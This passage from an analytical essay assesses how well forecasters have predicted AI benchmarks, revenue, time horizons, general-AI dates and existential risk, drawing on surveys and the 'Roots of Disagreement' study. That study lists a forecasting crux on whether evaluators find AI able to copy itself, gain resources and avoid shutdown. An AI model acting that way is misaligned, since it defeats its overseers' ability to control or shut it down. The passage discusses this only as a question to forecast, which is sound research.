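Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500. Those would be the chances of all four outcomes happening only if the outcomes were independent, but all four resulted from better language models. The forecasters' errors are therefore closer to one large mistake about language models than to four separate ones.

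The same tournament's forecasts for climate technology were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and experts' was 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Optimism about their own field, as well as knowledge of it, may therefore partly explain why the experts' AI forecasts were better.

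Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on those, though predicting no change would have been wrong about the Olympiad.

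Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than a funder could gain by choosing between experts and superforecasters. There is weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test, since participants differed little in accuracy and only some of the 38 questions were about AI. Even so, a funder can't yet use these scores to decide whose view of the distant future to trust, and the next questions don't settle until 2030.

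### Mathematics benchmarks from 2021 to 2023

Results on the MATH benchmark had already surprised forecasters once. In August and September 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created MATH, paid for forecasts of it and three other benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. For each question, forecasters predicted the best score by 30 June of each of the next four years and competed for a share of a $5,000 prize pool.

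When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the outcome was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their forecasts. But progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system.

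The MATH outcome depended on one Google model, whose results came out on the day the question closed. Steinhardt later wrote that it raised the record from 7% to 50%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, so the size of the error in any one year depends partly on when results happen to be published. The longer forecasts are better evidence of a real mistake. Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of just over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly high, but the record got there three years early.

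Better-paid forecasters also thought the result unlikely. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good record and its interest in AI, to forecast MATH scores in 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by then. Related forecasts changed little after the result arrived. A commenter under Steinhardt's post noticed that Metaculus' expected date for an Olympiad gold medal had hardly moved.

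In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast benchmark results for June 2023, and he scored his forecasts in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his median forecast was slightly too high. He slightly underestimated MMLU, where the result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus' forecasts from the same date were about as good. Both sets of forecasts had a lead time of 11 months, if anything longer than in the first contest, so a shorter lead time doesn't explain the improvement over 2021.

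The improvement may not have come from learning, either, because the good forecasts of 2022 came from people other than Hypermind's forecasters. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU, although they had an extra month of information. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

Superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament were slow to use published results too. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was 55%, barely above what Google's model scored around the time they answered. Steinhardt acknowledges that some superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better only because they had heard about the model. Either way, someone who had missed the paper could have corrected the forecast by reading it,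 without waiting for new evidence. By the final round, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's.

He ranked himself and Metaculus first, then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. The ranking was provisional because the tournament had no questions about 2023. To judge its 2024 forecasts early, he used Metaculus' newer forecast as a stand-in for the actual results. That forecast gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, an outcome to which they had given only a 5% chance.

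### AI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has a much larger set of AI questions, and its community did poorly on them. In the early-2023 data cited earlier for all topics, the community's average Brier score on AI questions was 0.254 a year before settlement, slightly worse than always answering 50%, and 0.205 a month before.

AI forecasts seem to have improved more with waiting (by 0.049) than forecasts on all topics (by 0.033), but only 13 AI questions were open a year ahead and 40 a month ahead, so a change in the mix of questions could easily produce the difference. On the same sets of AI questions, the site's weighted forecast scored worse a month ahead (0.142) than a year ahead (0.107), and it is unlikely that its forecasts really got worse as the date approached.

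Metaculus published its own analysis after a critic called its AI forecasts "near chance". For all 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, it averaged each forecast's score over the time the question was open. The community forecast scored 0.207 and the weighted forecast 0.182. In simulations where the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Much of the error may therefore come from questions whose outcomes were hard to predict. But 64 questions are too few to show that the community was well calibrated.

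Another 88 questions had a number or a date as the answer. Metaculus scored these by treating "will the outcome be below this value?" as a separate yes-or-no question for every possible value, then averaging the Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. That baseline is easy to beat, since it doesn't even use the current value of the quantity being forecast. Metaculus didn't compare its forecasters with predicting no change or extending the trend, the two rules that individuals in the Persuasion Tournament couldn't beat.

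The direction of the errors depended on the subject. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which paid for accuracy, had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of the predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 about the following year. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions did not include probabilities, so this record is as hard to interpret as that of most old technology forecasts.

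### The AI Digest survey of 2025

In the broadest test of year-ahead forecasts, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column shows the expected rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% means a perfect forecast.

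| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected share of the rise (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
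| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

By the same measure, Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 expected only 13% of the later rise in MATH scores. The 2025 respondents also judged their uncertainty about benchmarks reasonably well. Roughly a third of them gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, and on average 81% of those ranges contained it, compared with only 58% of the ranges for revenue.

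The respondents' revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The survey used a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and by December the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so a better starting figure would have raised their forecasts to $19 billion at most. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so those forecasts would still have been too low.

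Respondents did no better than a coin flip on the questions about risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area and raised its rating in the other three. The median respondent had given those three increases probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30%, the last being for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, and answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions can't establish much, but a funder concerned with AI risk might care more about them than about the benchmarks. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

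The survey also contains a natural experiment on the value of new evidence. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025), and partway through OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and afterwards it was about 10% above it. The lead time had shrunk by only a few weeks, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the o3 result.

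Different people answered before and after o3, which weakens the comparison, but the survey's rankings also suggest that later respondents forecast better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo came 8th of the 138 people who answered before o3 and 41st of all 413 on the leaderboard, so 12% of the later respondents beat him, compared with 5% of the other early ones.

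Some of the overshoot after o3 arose because different organizations measured its score. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, which measured the final outcome, never measured o3 above about 19%. Measurement changed on other benchmarks too. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. When a median forecast is within a point of the outcome, as on FrontierMath, that accuracy is therefore partly luck.

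Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This fits the Persuasion Tournament's finding that short-run accuracy doesn't show who is right about the long run. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much they matter.

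### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions for specific dates, which the group has checked against events. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

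The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. The forecasters averaged within each category first because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they chose a method that gave a lower figure.

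In August 2026 the same group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up. The group judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 less successful than its account of early 2026. In the scenario, the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority, but the group saw no sign of this.

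### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress in software work by their task time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a system completes at a given success rate. The measure suits forecasting because it has no maximum score, although METR needs hard enough tasks to measure it.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about measures like this one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Consulting more experts helps only with the disagreement.

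In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast the longest task time horizon that AI systems would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The best published figure was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result already exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

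A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is a little over one doubling, or one every seven months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, the figure would have reached between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel's medians are closer to the slower trend of earlier years, so its members may have discounted the recent speed-up or not known about it.

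The starting figure may also have misled the forecasters, as it did with revenue in 2025. METR has to test a model before it can publish a result, so the best published figure is always somewhat behind the best existing system. Forecasters can allow for this delay from the start.

The panel's answers to a related question imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected a system to reach 8 hours at the same success rate in 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so the experts expected roughly as much progress in the last eight months of 2026 as in the following three or four years. The medians come from separate questions and needn't fit together exactly, and someone who thinks progress may stop would give a late date even if she expects fast progress until then. Superforecasters said 2028, which is more consistent with their forecast for 2026.

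At the other extreme, a central version of the AI 2027 model from April 2025 projected a task time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, 35 times the experts' median. To reach that from the May figure, the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks for the rest of the year.

Yet in February the authors graded this measure at 104% of the model's pace. Both can be true because the model lets growth speed up over time, as AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) discusses. Such a curve looks much like steady growth at first, so staying on it for the first ten months was weak evidence for the steep part. The grade also depended on which curve the authors used. The pace was only 66% when measured against the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

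In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence the length of tasks AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The record was then just under 5 hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of less than 15. The next month, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote on the same blog in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

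She may never find out whether that is right. The 95% range around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She doubted that METR could build enough longer tasks to keep up with new systems. She also suspected that month-long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. If so, a system that could handle the pieces might suddenly manage much longer projects. Waiting until 2027 would not help much if nobody can measure these systems by then.

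### Whether forecasters still expect too little

The table lists forecasts for MATH, the Olympiad and task time horizons. The forecasts in the last three rows are for the end of 2026, so those rows show progress up to the date given.

| What people forecast | Who and when | Lead time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2025 | Hypermind, 2021 | Nearly 4 years | Just over 50% | Reached by June 2022 |
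| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt, July 2022 | 11 months | Slightly above 70% | 69.6% |
| MATH, 2024 | Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | About 2 years | 80% | Higher (they gave it 21.4%) |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Tournament's experts, 2022 | Nearly 3 years | 8.6% | Yes |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Nearly 3 years | 2.3% | Yes |
| 80% task time horizon, end of 2026 | AI 2027 model, April 2025 | 20 months | About 120 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
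| 50% task time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | 11 months | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |
| 80% task time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

If forecasts were wrong only because they were made far ahead, their errors would shrink as the date approached, and some forecasts would be too high and others too low. If forecasters consistently underestimated AI progress, outcomes would be above the median forecast at every lead time.

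Year-ahead forecasts of AI benchmarks improved between 2021 and 2025. The lead time hardly changed, so it can't explain the improvement, but the forecasters did change. In 2021 they were Hypermind contestants, professional forecasters with no particular commitment to AI. The 2025 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. Choosing people who follow the field closely may account for much of the improvement.

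These close followers show little sign of persistently underestimating benchmark progress. In 2025, results exceeded the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, but two of those differences were trivial. Cotra's forecasts for that year were too high on almost every benchmark, and the AI 2027 scenario was too fast. Revenue is the main exception, since both Cotra and the median respondent expected only about half of what the companies earned.

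The tendency to underestimate AI progress has been more persistent among generalists and the wider group of experts. They gave low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred from 2023 to 2025, and in spring 2026 AI progress nearly overtook their eight-month forecast within three weeks. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted. In 2022 they expected less from AI than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected slightly more on both questions about task time horizons. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

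A funder who raised every forecast of AI progress to correct for this tendency could make some of them less accurate. Benchmarks tend to rise together, so each year provides little more than one independent observation, and the lesson of one year can be wrong for the next. For example, raising the SWE-bench forecasts for 2025 because MATH scores rose faster than expected in 2022 would have made them worse. Cotra looked back at 2025 and concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. In the same post she gave her 24-hour forecast, and a month later she thought it was much too low.

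## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a few years, but nobody can yet check a forecast that general AI will arrive in 2045, or that AI has a 20% chance of destroying civilisation by 2100. Until the outcomes are known, researchers can only look for signs that forecasters are learning, such as whether rival groups' estimates move closer together, whether revisions keep going in the same direction, and whether opponents can agree in advance on evidence that would change their minds. These signs are poor substitutes for checking forecasts against outcomes, because a whole field can converge on a wrong answer.

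### Dates for general AI

In its surveys, the research group AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system that can imitate a person in conversation, pass a reading test and a school maths exam, and play an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can pass a two-hour conversation test, assemble a model car, and do well on a wide range of exams and programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

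The table shows the date by which each group's median forecaster, or each named person, gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports the figures in the oldest row, which come from a survey by Müller and Bostrom. The Metaculus figure for 2024 comes from a review by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Forecasters | When asked | What has to exist | 50% date |
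|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2012–13 | AI that can do most human tasks | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Published September 2026 | The same | 2042 |
| Metaculus, harder question | December 2024 | Conversation, model car, exams, programming | 2031 |
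| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | The same | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | Conversation, reading, school maths, video game | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | General AI | 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2025 | General AI | About 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
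| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The institute's dates are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' 50% chance by 2050 becomes roughly 40%, and their 50% date would be later than 2050.

The 2026 forecasts range from 2028 to 2050, and differences in definition explain only part of the spread. AI Impacts asks about every task, while the institute asks about every non-physical occupation. The AI Impacts definition sounds at least as demanding, yet its respondents gave an earlier date than the institute's experts. Wording also affects the answers within a single survey. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to fully automate all human occupations, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. The two dates should be close,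 because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The 69-year gap is several times larger than any revision between one survey and the next.

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, concluded that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably anticipate breakthroughs in AI, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. Later surveys give a funder little reason to disagree with him about the predicted dates, though changes in those dates might still be informative.

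### What a moving date shows

Between 2016 and 2026, the AI Impacts surveys' forecast date for general AI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Nobody knows yet whether the revision made the forecast more accurate. The newer date will be closer than the older one only if general AI arrives before about mid-2051. The surveys also reached different people each time, so part of the change may reflect who answered rather than a change of mind in the field.

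A median date can move without anyone learning anything. If general AI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year, the 50% date is always about 23 years away, so it moves one year later for every year that passes without general AI. The rule that expected future belief equals present belief applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, such as 2040, but not necessarily to a median date. Surveys would be much easier to check for bias if each one reported the chance of arrival by 2040.

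Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters react too little to each piece of evidence and then spend years catching up. A reader who noticed this pattern could forecast better by moving further in the same direction at once. The AI Impacts record is weak evidence of the pattern, because it contains only three revisions. All three were towards earlier dates, but if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The evidence is a little stronger than that figure implies, because quiet years should push the date later. However, the first revision was only one year, and the second, of 13 years, came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the movement looks like a reaction to one surprise.

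According to Todd, Metaculus forecasters thought in 2020 that general AI was about 50 years away, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 2031. Anyone extrapolating that trend would have expected the forecast date to be even earlier by 2026, but it was more than a year later than 2031.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved both ways. His median was 2027 when he and his co-authors began writing *AI 2027*, 2028 when they published it, and about 2030 by that November. His co-author Eli Lifland, who already expected a later date than Kokotajlo, also moved his forecast later in 2025. In the spring of 2026, both moved their forecasts earlier. These revisions don't suggest that the two habitually underreact, but they could include the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in geopolitical forecasts.

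The reasons for the revisions matter more to a funder than whether the forecasts moved earlier or later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model, and the new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. Most of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The forecasters could have made this correction in April by thinking longer about the model. In 2026 they moved the forecast earlier again because the length of tasks AI systems could complete had started growing faster, which they could learn only by waiting.

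### Older predictions

Dated predictions of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, and many of the dates have passed. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it was about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made.

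If that pattern had continued, a funder who waited 20 years for a better estimate would have found AI still forecast to be 20 years away. But the predictions came from different people, so they don't show that anyone kept postponing their own forecast. Publication probably exaggerates the pattern, since a forecast of AI in 20 years makes a better article than a forecast of AI in 200. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the pattern, because their forecast date was 45 years away in 2016 and about 16 years away in 2026, a drop of about 29 years in a decade.

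Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions cannot show whether experts know more than non-experts, because it did not record who was an expert. Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise was useless here. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had taken one column to show who was an expert, but it described how each person had reached the prediction. They agreed that this was a mistake.

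### Concerned experts and sceptical forecasters

Forecasters disagree far more about how dangerous general AI will be than about when it will arrive. In the Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Some readers thought the two sides had simply not talked enough.

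The institute tested this in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The recruitment therefore produced the large gap between the groups, and neither group represents its profession.

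The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for moderated video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Afterwards both sides could describe the opposing arguments well, but two months of discussion had barely narrowed the disagreement. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

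Both groups expected powerful AI. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. They differed on what would follow. Many sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that people would notice the danger and respond. The concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something more intelligent. Sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and concerned participants expected it in 2045. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, which sceptics put at 30% and concerned participants at 40%.

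### Looking for evidence that both sides would accept

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk by 2100. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk if the answer was "yes". The organisers used those answers to calculate the estimate for a "no".

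Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change her estimate. Let u be her estimate of the risk today, c the chance that the question settles "yes", and u₁ and u₀ her estimates after a "yes" and a "no". Then

value of information = c · D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) · D(u₀, u),

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

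D is the improvement in a forecaster's expected logarithmic score from replacing an old estimate, b, with a better one, a. The formula therefore gives the expected accuracy gain, on the logarithmic scale, from waiting for the answer to one question. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that the answer to a question will be "yes", which would move her estimate to 28%, while a "no" would move it to 15.7%. Learning the answer gives her about 2% of the gain she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The variance formula gives almost the same share on the Brier scale, with a gain of 0.0034 out of 0.16.

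The table shows median answers to several of the questions. Each median can come from a different person, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Question, settling by 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Risk by 2100 if "yes" | Risk by 2100 if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
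| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Do three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Does the median superforecaster put extinction risk from AI at 5% or more? | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Does US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
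| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so this is probably more than conformity. But sceptics would learn nothing from safety researchers changing their minds, and the groups' lists of best questions had nothing in common apart from the questions about peers. Economic growth, a popular topic in arguments about AI, was uninformative to the median member of both groups.

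The best single question was worth 5% as much as certain knowledge for at least half of the concerned group, and 10% as much for at least half of the sceptics. The sceptics' figure depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41% depending on the answer. On the Brier scale, that question is worth only 1.4% as much as certain knowledge, because both changes are small in percentage points. The right scale for a funder depends on whether she would change what she funds if a small risk tripled.

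### How the 5% was computed

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts, using all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR, which measures task time horizons, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. The median pair for that question was "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", a concerned participant.

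Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would stay near 0.2%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19 points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that combined probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the original gap.

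Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and appear to have applied that percentage to the original gap in points. About 95% of the disagreement remains whether the reduction is calculated on the logarithmic scale or directly in points.

The convergence comes entirely from using the combined 22% probability that the dangerous abilities will appear. At Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own estimate to fall and she knows Blake's will barely change. At Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because he thinks the abilities probably won't appear and Yael will then become less worried.

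This is a general obstacle to settling the argument by waiting. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate to 1%. By the same reasoning, a sceptic at 0.12% must think there is less than a 1% chance that evidence will ever raise her estimate to 20%. But a concerned participant can consistently think it quite likely that her estimate will end up close to zero, since she puts the chance of no catastrophe at 80%. If the groups do converge, both should expect this to happen mostly because uneventful years reassure the concerned.

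### What a funder would learn by 2030

Unlike Blake and Yael, a funder who trusts neither group completely would also learn from the answer which group to believe. Suppose she gives the two groups equal weight and treats each group's medians in the table as one person's views. Her estimate of the risk starts at about 12%. The concerned group gives a 25% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities by 2030, and the sceptics give 1%, so she puts it at 13%. Such a finding would be strong evidence for the concerned group, and her estimate of the risk would double to 24%. Without it, her estimate would fall to 10%.

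Her expected Brier score improves by 0.0023, about 2% of the most she could gain. Most of that improvement comes from the less likely answer. If she would fund the same work at a probability of 10%, 12% or 24%, waiting does not improve her decisions.

Even this may be generous, because it assumes the camp with the better forecast for 2030 also has better judgement about 2100. The Persuasion Tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk. In its own summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much the 2030 results should count.

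This calculation may understate the value of waiting because it covers only one listed question at a time. A funder who waits until 2030 will see the answers to all of them, along with whatever else happens that nobody thought to ask about. Participants didn't say how they would respond to several surprises at once, so the study can't be used to estimate the value of waiting for the whole period. The most informative event of the next few years may well not be among the 250 ideas.

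The participants' own behaviour supports the reply, since people seem to be bad at predicting what will change their estimates. Concerned participants mostly expected their estimates to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies. Yet six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. The group's median fell by five points in two months, whereas the best listed question was expected to close the gap by one point in seven years.

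Some of these estimates were fragile, however, so a change in them doesn't necessarily show that the forecasters learned something. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median estimate of the risk if the answer turned out to be "yes" was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar version, it was 17%, below their starting point. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the Persuasion Tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, according to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among experts and superforecasters.

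One sceptic found an error in his forecast without any new evidence. He realised that he had about a 50% chance of changing his estimate within seven years, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. This implied that his current estimate was too low, so he immediately multiplied it by ten. A funder can also check today whether she expects her own estimate to move in a particular direction.

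### Events since 2023

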